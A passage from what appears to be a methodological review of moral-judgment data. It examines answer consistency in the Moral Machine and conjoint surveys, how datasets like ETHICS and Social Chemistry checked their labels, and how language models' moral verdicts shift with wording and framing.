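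This kind of balancing does not remove careless answers. Suppose that 10% of clicks go to the left-hand outcome whatever it shows. Half of those clicks spare the younger group and half spare the older one, so they favor neither group, but they shrink the measured preference. If the other clicks spare the younger group 50 percentage points more often than the older one, the overall gap will be only 45 points.

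Awad and colleagues checked for order effects by estimating each preference separately from the scenarios users saw first, second, and so on up to thirteenth. The estimates were very similar, and no difference between them changed the direction of a preference. This is good evidence that the averages did not drift during a session. It is weaker evidence that individuals were consistent, because their changes can cancel out, and the check would not detect an effect of the preceding case, such as the one O'Hara and colleagues found with trolley problems.

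Their check on position is much weaker because it could not have detected a bias towards one side. They estimated each preference once from the groups on the left and once from the groups on the right, and found nearly the same results. But the two estimates have to match, apart from small differences due to weighting, because users who don't spare one group must spare the other. Suppose users spare the left-hand group 90% of the time when it is the younger one and 40% of the time when it is the older one, which is a strong bias towards the left. The left-hand estimate is 90 − 40 = 50 points. Right-hand groups then survive 60% of the time when younger and 10% when older, which also gives 50 points. The share of all choices that spared the left-hand group would be more informative, because it should be 50% if position makes no difference.

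### Accidental repeats

Awad and colleagues considered it "extremely improbable" that anyone would see the same scenario twice, because there were about 26 million possible scenarios. But more than four fifths of these contrast larger and smaller groups, and only 8,298 contrast ages. If groups of one to five people were equally common, a fifth of the age scenarios shown had one person on each side, and there are only 108 different scenarios of this kind.

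The two age scenarios in a session would then be identical scenarios of this kind about once in 2,700 sessions. Users completed 2.86 million sessions, so roughly 1,000 should contain such a repeat, unless the software blocked duplicates. People who completed more than one session would have added repeats across sessions.

Awad and colleagues published the individual answers with anonymous user numbers, so a researcher could look for these repeats and use them to estimate self-agreement. The estimate would mostly describe very simple scenarios. The researcher would also need to treat repeats from different sessions separately, because the website showed users a summary of their choices after each session, and some may have changed their answers in response.

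### Did people want to choose at all?

The Moral Machine is a conjoint survey, which varies many attributes at once so that researchers can infer the weight of each from people's choices. Averaged over all the other attributes, users spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older one, so the younger group survived about 74.5% of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 6 points.

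Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine website didn't let respondents say they wanted to treat people equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. One group had to choose whom the car would save, and 87.7% chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

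If the two groups were comparable, at least 85% of people would both save women when forced to choose and prefer equal treatment when given that option. A repeat check would not have revealed this, since someone who thinks gender should not matter but always saves the woman when forced to choose will give consistent answers.

In a reply, Awad and colleagues conceded that their users could not state a preference for equality. But they pointed out that every scenario involved at least two moral considerations, so users who wanted to ignore age could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the averages.

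They also criticized the wording of the new option. The first two options were to "kill" one group and save the other, while the third, to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run another survey, whose third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it on most questions, but on half of them the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 points.

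Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that treating people equally does not specify what a car should do. They made the impartial option more concrete by offering 102 participants a definite rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. All three rules ignore personal features, but participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

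| Wording of the third option | Gender | Social status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | – | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 84.7% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 73.5% | 41.2% |

The objection holds for gender under every wording, but the majority for equality on age disappears once people have to say what the car should do. The comparison is rough because each row comes from a different sample, and people may have rejected a particular rule rather than impartiality itself.

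Awad and colleagues also used sliders that let 585,531 users adjust their apparent preferences after a session. The midpoint, which meant treating both groups equally, was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age. Social status was the only attribute on which the sliders clearly contradicted the scenario choices. However, the sliders started at a rough estimate based on the user's own choices, which probably pulled the final positions towards those choices.

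### Identical choices, different answers

The dispute is about what people's choices mean, but the choices may also be inconsistent. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint surveys on topics such as housing developments, climate agreements, political candidates and immigrants. Participants made five choices between two profiles, then faced the first choice again with the profiles' positions swapped. Depending on the survey, 73% to 81% of participants chose the same profile both times, which Clayton and colleagues summarize as about 75%.

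The averages were nevertheless highly reproducible. Clayton and colleagues compared 170 estimated effects with the original publications and found a median within-survey correlation of 0.9. A replication can agree this closely with the original and still repeat its underestimate, because random errors shrink the effects by a similar proportion each time.

The complexity of the choices seems to matter more than carelessness. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check, and in another survey, people gave the same answer to simple political questions 87% to 97% of the time after about a week, compared with 79.5% for conjoint choices about candidates with similar views.

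People also seem to become less consistent as time passes. In a survey about housing developments, Clayton and colleagues found that volunteers agreed with their own earlier answers 88% of the time within a session and 79% between sessions. Fewer people completed the second session, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that more than half of the contradictions between sessions would have occurred even without the delay.

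### How the correction works

Clayton and colleagues propose correcting the averages for these errors. They assume that each person prefers one of the two options, and that a certain share of answers are swapped, meaning that the person picks the other option by mistake. The procedure has three steps:

1. Repeat the first choice at the end of the survey, as in the eight reruns, and calculate self-agreement.
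2. Convert self-agreement into an error rate τ, using the formula given earlier.
3. Divide each estimated effect by 1 − 2τ. To correct a simple percentage, such as the share of people who chose A, subtract τ first and then divide.

To see why the last step works, suppose that a share p of people really prefer A. Those people choose A unless they make a mistake, and everyone else chooses A only by mistake. The observed share is therefore:

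p × (1 − τ) + (1 − p) × τ = τ + p × (1 − 2τ)

When a researcher subtracts one observed share from another to get an effect, the τ added to each share cancels out. This leaves the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2τ, so dividing by 1 − 2τ recovers the true difference.

For example, suppose that in a kidney survey with 75% self-agreement, 64% of people choose Patient A when only she has children, and 50% choose her when neither patient does. The apparent effect of having children is 14 points. Here τ is 0.146 and 1 − 2τ is 0.707. The corrected shares are:

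(0.64 − 0.146) / 0.707 = 0.70

(0.50 − 0.146) / 0.707 = 0.50

The corrected effect is therefore 20 points. The 50% share stays the same because errors in the two directions cancel out when opinion is evenly divided.

Nobody knows the true self-agreement of Moral Machine users, so applying the correction to their choices is purely hypothetical. If it were 75%, the preference for sparing the young would rise from 49 to 69 points, and the share of people who prefer to spare the younger group would be about 85% instead of 74.5%. Other assumptions give other results:

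| Assumed self-agreement | Error rate | Preference for the young | Preference for staying on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 49 points | 6.0 points |
| 90% | 5.3% | 55 points | 6.7 points |
| 80% | 11.3% | 63 points | 7.7 points |
| 75% | 14.6% | 69 points | 8.5 points |

Average self-agreement on the age scenarios must have been at least 62%, because people who answered almost at random could not have produced the published preference of 49 points for sparing the young. It would be exactly 62% only if everyone preferred sparing the young and every choice to spare the old was a mistake.

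There is some evidence that misunderstandings weakened the measured preferences. The scenarios used small icons, and users could click a button to read a description of the characters. Awad and colleagues found stronger preferences among users who did. Those users may have been more careful, but either way, the less informed answers seem to have weakened the average preferences.

### Comparing groups of people

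If all the attributes have the same error rate, the correction multiplies every effect by the same number, so the Moral Machine's ranking of preferences would stay the same. Comparisons between groups of people are more likely to change, because some groups answer more consistently than others.

In one of the samples collected by Clayton and colleagues, self-agreement was 80% for women and 69% for men. If those figures applied to the Moral Machine, a true 20-point preference for sparing women would appear as more than 15 points in women's answers but about 12 in men's. Awad and colleagues did find a stronger preference for sparing women among female users. Some of that difference could come from men answering less consistently.

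Clayton and colleagues used their eight surveys to calculate several thousand such differences between groups. The correction increased about 82% of them, reduced 12% and reversed 5%. For example, in one of the original surveys, Republicans had appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, and the correction reversed this.

The Moral Machine's best-known results are differences between countries, which Awad and colleagues grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Inconsistent answers alone probably can't explain these clusters, because inconsistency would weaken all of a country's preferences together. But the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for sparing women and the young. The Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for the young, but its preference for people who cross legally was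 about as strong as elsewhere. The sizes of the differences are less certain, because correcting them for inconsistency would require a separate estimate of self-agreement for each country.

### Correcting instead of filtering

A filter based on the repeated choice would drop everyone who contradicted themselves, about a quarter of participants. If everyone makes mistakes 15% of the time, this would shrink the sample without making the other answers more accurate, because the remaining people would still make mistakes on 15% of the choices that were not repeated. The filter would work better if a small group of careless people made most of the mistakes.

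The correction estimates how much the errors have shrunk the overall result. It keeps every answer, so the makeup of the sample stays the same. Clayton and colleagues often found lower self-agreement among younger, male and non-white participants, so a filter would remove a larger share of them.

The correction cannot show which answers are wrong, so it can help a researcher who wants to know how much the public cares about age, but not a developer who needs a reliable label for each scenario. The correction also makes the results less precise, because dividing by 0.707 enlarges the random sampling error along with the effect, and the error rate is itself an estimate. In simulations by Clayton and colleagues, the corrected results were still closer to the truth overall than the uncorrected ones, except when the true effect was close to zero and errors were very common.

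For surveys without repeats, they suggest borrowing self-agreement from a similar study or estimating it from existing answers. The second method compares different choices by the same person. The fewer attributes differ between two choices, the more often people pick the same side, so a researcher can extend the trend to the point where nothing differs. In all eight surveys, this estimate came close to the self-agreement measured with actual repeats. The Moral Machine would be a harder case because its six contrasts use different sets of characters.

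### When the correction goes wrong

The method applies only to forced choices between two options, and it requires a person's two answers to be independent apart from their underlying preference. If people repeated their first answer from memory, the correction would be too small. The method also can't detect errors that occur both times. A user who always mistakes the doctor icon for an ordinary man will answer consistently, as will one who always saves the woman but would rather treat everyone equally.

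A more doubtful assumption is that mistakes are unrelated to what people prefer. Clayton and colleagues support it with evidence that self-agreement hardly depends on the content of the choice. They tested 48 pairs of news articles in two samples, and a pair's self-agreement in one sample did not reliably predict its self-agreement in the other. Complicated wording and similarity between the options also had little effect, except in very artificial cases.

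In the kidney studies, however, people were much more consistent on easy pairs than on controversial ones. The Moral Machine probably has a similar mixture, since most people should find it easier to choose between a child and a cat than between an athlete and an ordinary adult. If self-agreement were 95% for humans versus pets but 65% for fitness, the correct multipliers would be 1.05 and 1.83. Using 1.41 for both, as 75% self-agreement implies, would overstate the preference for humans over pets and understate the preference about fitness, and could rank the attributes incorrectly. A researcher could avoid this by repeating several scenarios from each contrast, though this would be more expensive than repeating one.

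The correction also assumes that everyone has a preference. Suppose that 60% of people always spare the younger group and the other 40% have no preference and choose at random. The younger group then survives 80% of the time, and self-agreement is also 80%. From these two figures, the correction would produce an estimate that 89% of people prefer to spare the young, which wrongly includes most of the people with no preference.

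Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is inappropriate if changed answers reflect real variation in how much people value the options, rather than mistakes. They think such variation is unlikely to explain the changes in most surveys, because the choices are difficult and have few consequences for respondents. Real variation seems more plausible for moral choices, because many people prefer not to favor either side when given that option. Offering that option would help identify undecided respondents, but it would add a third answer, and the correction works only for questions with two.

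## How the main text datasets of moral judgment checked their labels

Unlike surveys that estimate averages, text datasets need each label to be reliable, because developers use the labels to train models and to mark each of a model's answers right or wrong. Most papers behind the best-known datasets do not report asking anyone the same question twice. Where researchers checked the labels, they usually compared answers from different people.

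### Where the labels come from

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers then labelled them. About 11,000 longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

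Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts from the same forum for *Scruples*, with a median of eight verdicts per story. They kept the full distribution of verdicts instead of a single label. A second part of the dataset, Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions, and workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

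Lourie and colleagues designed their models to separate controversy among people from the models' own uncertainty. But because each person judged a case only once, firm disagreement can't be distinguished from indecision about a close case.

Lourie and colleagues asked 1,000 additional people to judge the same 20 pairs and tested whether a few underlying traits could explain the pattern of answers. If people disagreed because they had a few different moral outlooks, someone's answers to some pairs should help predict their other answers. The traits explained very little. Lourie and colleagues point out that the pairs combine unrelated actions and that often neither is clearly worse, so many of the answers may have been close calls. People could also have steady views that are specific to each pair, and only asking the same people again would show which explanation is right.

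*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", which workers wrote and labeled in several ways. Some of these labels do not record the worker's own moral judgment. For the main moral label, workers had to record how good or bad the rule makes the action sound, even if they disagreed. They could express disagreement only indirectly, by estimating how many people would accept the rule. Repeating the main label would therefore mostly test whether a worker reads the rule the same way twice. Repeating the label for cultural pressure would come closer to testing the worker's own judgment, because workers answered that question according to their own feelings.

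The dataset has 365,000 sets of labels. Since 20,000 of them cover just 400 rules, labelled by 50 workers each, at least about four fifths of the rules must have only one set. The 400 rules are useful for studying disagreement. For example, women and people in cities expected slightly more agreement with the judgments, a pattern that random wavering would not produce. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reused these 400 rules, but its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' demographics because the public data don't include them.

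Some workers may also have labelled the same rule more than once by accident. Only about 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are unique, and 137 workers did all the labelling. If they had shared it evenly, about 1 in 137 of the roughly 32,000 duplicates would have gone to someone who had already labelled a copy, giving more than 200 repeats. There would be more if a few workers did most of the labelling. A researcher with records of who labelled what could use these repeats to estimate how often workers agreed with themselves, although the same rule may read differently next to a different situation.

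For *Moral Stories* (2020), Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues asked workers to choose a norm and write a short story with two possible actions, one that follows the norm and one that violates it. The label comes from the writing task, so an item can enter the dataset without anyone independently judging the action. The researchers then removed inadequate stories in a validation round, reducing the total from about 14,000 to 12,000.

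The Commonsense Norm Bank, used to train the moral question-answering model Delphi, combines judgments from existing datasets, including the four above. It therefore inherits any unstable labels they contain.

The Moral Foundations Twitter and Reddit corpora record which moral concerns a text expresses, such as harm, cheating or betrayal. An annotator can recognize an appeal to loyalty without agreeing with it. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) reports that several trained annotators labelled each of 35,000 tweets, and at least three from a team of five labelled each of 16,123 Reddit comments.

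In the table below, "not reported" means that the researchers don't describe the check, though they may have done it. "Not done" means that their data collection method ruled it out. For the two Moral Foundations corpora, a dash marks points that Mokhberian and colleagues do not describe.

| Dataset | Who judged each item | What the researchers discarded | Repeats and self-agreement | Paraphrases | Random order |
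|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, written scenarios | 3, 5 or 7 workers besides the writer | Items with too little agreement | Not reported | Not reported | In the ranking task |
| ETHICS, Reddit posts | Forum users, at least 100 votes | Posts with less than 95% agreement | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| Scruples, stories | Forum users, median 8 | Deleted or very short posts, for example | Not done | Not done | Not done |
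| Scruples, Dilemmas | 5 workers, or 10 for test items | Duplicate pairs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Usually 1 worker, 50 for 400 rules | No agreement rule reported | Not reported | Not done; writers had to avoid them | Not reported |
| Moral Stories | The writer, then a validation round | About 2,000 inadequate stories | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
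| Commonsense Norm Bank | Depends on the original dataset | Depends on the original dataset | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited |
| Moral Foundations Twitter | Several trained annotators | – | – | – | – |
| Moral Foundations Reddit | At least 3 of 5 trained annotators | – | – | – | – |

Forbes and colleagues told writers for Social Chemistry 101 not to submit paraphrases, because they wanted each rule for a situation to express a different idea. A writer could not submit both "It's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned" and a reworded version. This gave the dataset more variety for the same money, but it also excluded pairs that could have shown whether labels depend on wording.

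### How ETHICS filtered by agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases. They told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing, had separate workers label each example, and discarded those with low agreement. The rule depended on the task:

- For justice, duties and short commonsense scenarios, five workers labelled each example, and at least four had to agree.
- For virtues, three workers judged whether a character trait fitted a scenario, and all three had to agree.
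- For well-being, seven workers ranked scenarios from most to least pleasant, and a majority had to agree with the ranking.

These rules compare one answer from each of several people, so an item can pass even if many of them would change their answers the next day. The table gives an item's chance of passing, depending on how often workers give the label the writer intended. The well-being figures are for a single pair of scenarios.

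| Answers that match the intended label | 4 of 5 must agree | 3 of 3 must agree | 4 of 7 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 13% | 50% |
| 70% | 53% | 34% | 87% |
| 80% | 74% | 51% | 97% |
| 90% | 92% | 73% | 99.7% |

Suppose everyone gives the intended label 80% of the time. By the formula given earlier, each person would contradict herself on about a third of repeats, yet the item would have a 74% chance of passing the four-of-five rule. Even an item on which everyone guesses would have a 19% chance of passing, or 38% if the four workers only had to agree with each other and not with the writer.

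The filter also doesn't distinguish wavering from disagreement between workers. With one answer from each of five workers, an item that every worker gives the intended label 80% of the time has the same chance of passing as an item that 80% of workers always give that label and 20% never do. So the filter removes some items on which people hold firm, opposing views and keeps some on which most people waver.

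The four-of-five rule does improve the dataset. Suppose that 90% of the original items are clear, with 98% of answers matching the intended label, and 10% are close calls, with 70% matching. The rule then reduces the share of close calls from 10% to about 6%. If the writers followed their instructions, there were probably few close calls to begin with, and most ETHICS labels may be quite stable, but agreement among five people is only weak evidence that any particular label is stable.

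With many more answers, agreement can be evidence of stability, as it was for the uncontroversial kidney pairs. If 95% of a large number of independent votes go the same way, average self-agreement on a yes/no verdict must be at least 90%. The Reddit posts in ETHICS had to meet this 95% standard with at least 100 votes.

But these votes were not independent. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on comments with a clear verdict, so one popular comment could supply most of the 100 votes. Users can also upvote a comment because it is funny, and they can read other people's verdicts before giving their own. Lourie and colleagues counted each direct reply as one verdict, which keeps one comment from dominating but doesn't stop users from influencing each other.

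The ETHICS paper gives the number of examples only after cleaning, and according to its data documentation, the researchers did not save the raw data. Nobody can now find out how many items failed, or whether those items were badly written, close calls or matters of firm disagreement.

Another filter may have raised the share of wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models and built a harder test set from the examples on which the models did worst. Wrong labels should be common among these examples, because a model that has learned the right pattern will fail to predict them. If 2% of all labels were wrong, and the models missed nearly all of those examples and 15% of the rest, about 12% of the missed examples would have wrong labels. The researchers describe an additional round of agreement filtering for the normal test set but not for the hard one. A low score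 on the hard set may therefore partly reflect wrong labels.

They also had ten workers in India label each short commonsense test scenario. The majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences. This tests whether new people reproduce the labels. Some labels would probably also have changed with a second group from the original countries, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 6.1% mismatch has anything to do with India.

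### Contrasting pairs are the opposite of paraphrases

Many ETHICS scenarios come in pairs with similar wording but different labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the close-door button. Hendrycks and colleagues used such pairs to keep models from succeeding by recognizing superficial cues. A model that has only learned to associate elevators with politeness will get one of the two scenarios wrong.

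These contrasting pairs change something morally relevant, so the judgment should change too. They look like paraphrases because most of the words stay the same, but a paraphrase should leave the judgment unchanged.

The two checks also catch different mistakes. An annotator who labels everything "wrong" passes every paraphrase check but fails every contrasting pair, while one who reacts to any change in wording may do well on contrasting pairs and badly on paraphrases. Passing a contrasting pair shows that an annotator noticed the relevant detail that day, but she might judge one of the scenarios differently a week later. To detect carelessness with these pairs, a dataset builder would have to show both versions to the same person, and a random guesser would still get both right a quarter of the time.

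Hendrycks and colleagues tried something close to a paraphrase on a model. In a scenario about advising a woman to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool", changing her name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the model's probability that the advice was clearly wrong from 55% to 46%. They don't report a similar test with annotators.

A contrasting pair can fail if people don't think the changed detail matters. In one of the Moral Stories, the norm is to respect others at work. James follows it by getting a salad for lunch and violates it by getting an Indian takeaway curry whose smell annoys his colleagues. Many people would find both lunches acceptable. In another story, the action labeled immoral is driving to work in an SUV instead of cycling. These labels are correct under Emelin and colleagues' definition, which only requires the action to violate the story's norm, but the data don't support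 reading them as judgments about what is immoral.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) checked this more directly for a small set of contrasting pairs. They studied whether language models process moral questions differently from questions about etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. Each pair has a better and a worse version, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing each pair's intended category.

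The researchers set the rule for accepting a pair before collecting any ratings. At least four of the five annotators had to pick the intended version as better, and at least four had to identify the intended kind of standard (moral, another norm, or none). The median rating of how moral the difference was also had to be high enough for moral pairs and low enough for the others.

| Intended category | Pairs rated | Pairs kept |
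|---|---|---|
| Moral | 89 | 80 |
| Another kind of norm | 113 | 107 |
| No judgment of conduct | 40 | 40 |

An item is much less likely to pass by luck when annotators answer several questions about it. If all five annotators guessed, at least four would pick the intended version 19% of the time and the intended one of three categories about 5% of the time. If the guesses were independent, fewer than 1% of pairs would meet both conditions. The ratings still do not show whether the annotators would give the same answers later. Liga and colleagues report how many pairs failed in each category. The filter removed a tenth of the moral pairs and none of the pairs that involved no judgment of conduct.

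### Does removing disputed items produce better models?

Mokhberian and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning moral data on the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a similar collection of news articles. One method removed whole texts on which annotators disagreed, and the other removed individual labels that looked out of place.

They measured disagreement about a text by the entropy of its labels. This is the sum of −p × log p over the categories, where p is the share of the text's labels in a category. It is zero when all the labels are the same and highest when they are spread evenly across the categories.

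Entropy does not fit the Twitter corpus well, because annotators could choose several labels for each tweet. Suppose four annotators all label a tweet about police violence as both "harm" and "cheating". They agree completely, but half the labels are "harm" and half are "cheating", so the entropy is 1 (with base-2 logarithms), the same as if two people had chosen only "harm" and two only "cheating". A filter based on entropy would therefore tend to remove tweets that express more than one moral concern. The news collection has the opposite problem. Many of its passages have zero entropy simply because only one person highlighted them.

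The second method uses a language model to measure how similar the texts are. For each label on a text, the researchers calculated its average distance from other texts with that label (a) and from texts with the closest alternative label (b). The score is:

(b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a text is at an average distance of 0.8 from texts labelled "harm" and 0.6 from texts labelled "authority", a "harm" label on it scores −0.25. The method removes the labels with the lowest scores and keeps other people's labels on the same text.

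Removing labels this way improved the trained models' accuracy on all three datasets, whereas removing data at random did not. Removing high-entropy texts helped on the Twitter corpus, helped slightly on the Reddit corpus and did not help on the news articles.

However, the researchers filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test also became easier, and a model could score higher without having learned more. Comparing with random removal doesn't solve this, because random removal leaves the test about as hard as before. The second method is also somewhat circular, because one language model removes labels that don't fit the wording of the text, and another then has to predict the labels that remain. Testing whether the cleaning helps would require filtering only the training data.

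*MM-SCALE* (2026), by Park, Deng and colleagues, provides evidence of how much an easier test can matter. The dataset has 21,977 short descriptions of actions, each paired with an image showing the setting. Three annotators rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5. The researchers checked how often one annotator's ratings put two actions in the same order as the other two annotators' ratings did, and how often a model's ratings matched the human order.

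| Items included | One person against the other two | Range for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | 53.0–62.0% |
| Without the most disputed items (standard deviation above 1) | 79.9% | 58.3–66.4% |

The best model result rose by more than 4 points, although the models had not changed. Human scores rose even more, partly because the filter had removed items on which people disagreed.

Mokhberian and colleagues also give an example of what such filters can lose. One tweet welcomes the arrest of six police officers after the death of Freddie Gray, and annotators seem to have labeled it according to whether they supported the police. These labels may be stable, and they show a real moral disagreement. Mokhberian and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels instead of only the majority label, which would let later users decide what to remove.

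### Why confirming an answer is not a repeat

Park and colleagues gave some annotators a second chance to answer. While annotators worked, a vision-language model, which can process both text and images, predicted a rating for each action. If its prediction differed from the annotator's rating by at least one point, the interface prompted her to confirm or change her answer. Otherwise, it prompted her to suggest another action for the same image. The model could not overwrite ratings.

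Annotators rechecked their answers for 5,284 of the 21,977 actions (24%) and changed their rating in 366 of these cases (6.9%). This probably doesn't mean that self-agreement was 93%, which would be remarkably high for a five-point scale. By comparison, people changed 49% of their ratings of sacrificial dilemmas after a week, though on a seven-point scale.

An independent repeat hides the first answer and gives the annotator no reason to think it was wrong. Here the annotator had just given her rating, so she could confirm it without judging again. The request to confirm it also suggested that it might be wrong. Some people will then reconsider, others will defend their answer, and others will click whatever gets them to the next item fastest. The low rate of changes is similar to the 5.3% in the Reddit conflicts experiment, where people also answered again almost immediately.

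The reconfirmed items were also not a random sample, because the model was more likely to disagree with unusual ratings. These probably include many slips, so people may have had more reason to change them than most of their other answers. This would make 6.9% too high as an estimate for the whole dataset, while any memory of earlier answers would make it too low. The two errors could differ greatly in size.

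It is also unclear how many ratings the procedure covered. The three ratings of each action had an average standard deviation of 0.68, so annotators must have disagreed on at least 29% of the actions. If the model predicted whole numbers, its prediction for each of those actions differed from at least one annotator's rating by a point or more. But annotators reconfirmed ratings for only 24% of actions, so the procedure probably did not apply to every rating.

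Another problem is that only annotators who disagree with the model are asked to reconsider. An annotator might waver between 2 and 4 on an action for which the model predicts 4. She is asked again only if she answers 2, and sometimes she will then switch to 4. Her average rating moves towards the model's prediction even though her view has not changed. A real repeat would ask her again whichever answer she gave.

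The effect on MM-SCALE is probably small, because annotators changed only 366 ratings. Park and colleagues report that leaving out the reconfirmed items changed a standard ranking score by less than 0.01. This is weak evidence of a small effect, because the score was between 0.93 and 0.96 for every model they tested, including some that did little better than chance at ordering actions for the same image. They also acknowledge that they did not test how using a different model would have affected the actions annotators suggested.

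The same interface could collect genuine repeats, but it would need to pick actions at random, regardless of what the model predicted, and show them again in a later session with the earlier rating hidden.

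## Moral test sets that vary wording and order for AI models

Tests of AI models often include the stability checks that most text datasets lack. Researchers ask a model the same moral question many times, with different wordings and option orders, and count how often the answer changes. They rarely check the human labels in these test sets in the same way.

### MoralChoice

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced the MoralChoice dataset and used it to survey 28 language models. It has 687 scenarios with one clearly better action, such as braking for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In another 680, neither action is clearly better, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Three templates turn each scenario into a question:

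- **A/B:** Which would you do? Answer A or B.
- **Repeat:** Which would you do? Answer by repeating one of the two actions.
- **Compare:** Do you prefer the first action over the second? Answer yes or no.

Each of the three templates lists the actions in both orders, which makes six forms. The researchers collected five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones. They cleared the model's context before every question, so no answer could depend on an earlier one.

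Averaging over the six forms stops position from favoring either action, but it can also hide a bias. A model that always picks the first action and a model that answers at random will both choose each action half the time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) raises this problem against comparisons of models' values, and includes MoralChoice among its targets. But Scherrer and colleagues also calculate a score that tells these two models apart:

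consistency = 1 − the average over all forms of [p × log₂(p / m) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − m))]

Here p is how often the model chooses a given action in one form, and m is the average of p over all forms. For the random model, p and m are both 0.5, so the expression in brackets is 0 and consistency is 1. For the model that always picks the first action, p is 1 in half the forms and 0 in the others, so the expression is always 1 and consistency is 0.

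The score depends on the number of answers. With five per form, a model answering at random would average about 0.86, because chance alone makes its answers differ between forms. The researchers' threshold for calling a model consistent, 0.6, is also lenient. A model that chose an action 85% of the time in half the forms and 15% in the others would score 0.61, although its usual answer depended entirely on the form.

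Most of the 28 models gave confident answers, but some models' answers depended on the form of the question. These models are now long out of date. Later test sets use similar designs. For example, *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models dilemmas in four prompt variations, including some with the actions switched.

The human labels in MoralChoice were tested much less. GPT-4 wrote 1,142 clear scenarios, with instructions to make Action 1 the obvious choice. After the researchers had removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, three annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered the question "Is action 1 clearly preferred over action 2?" for each one, and a majority vote decided which to keep. Scherrer and colleagues don't report repeating this question or swapping the actions, so an annotator's tendency to say yes would always have favoured the intended answer.

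The researchers themselves decided that neither action was clearly better in the ambiguous scenarios. Annotators recorded only which rules each action broke, such as "do not deceive".

### Retelling everyday conflicts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied stories for Scruples and ETHICS. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They could also ask for more information.

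The researchers ran each original dilemma three times and took the most common verdict as the baseline. They also changed how they asked for the verdict, using a smaller sample. These are the average rates at which verdicts differed from the baseline:

| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | Mention that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
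| Point of view | Retell the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Move them to the system prompt, which precedes the user's message | 22.5% |
| Open question | Give only the dilemma, without asking for a verdict | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface changes had little effect beyond the models' ordinary randomness, but they measured the two differently. They put randomness at 4% to 13%, which is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree. The table instead compares one new answer with the most common of the three, which leaves fewer chances for disagreement. GPT-4.1's three runs disagreed on 3.9% of dilemmas, so a fourth identical run should have differed from the most common answer on only about 1% to 3%. Surface changes altered 7.3% of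 its verdicts, so they probably did have a small effect.

The effect of point of view is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the answer options along with the story. Models chose from the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, and from labels such as "At fault" for the retellings. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. Giving models the original story with the new labels would separate the two effects.

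The persuasion changes add information that might matter, so they are not paraphrases. They also had some unexpected effects. In one dilemma, the narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea despite her anxiety. When the rewritten version ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

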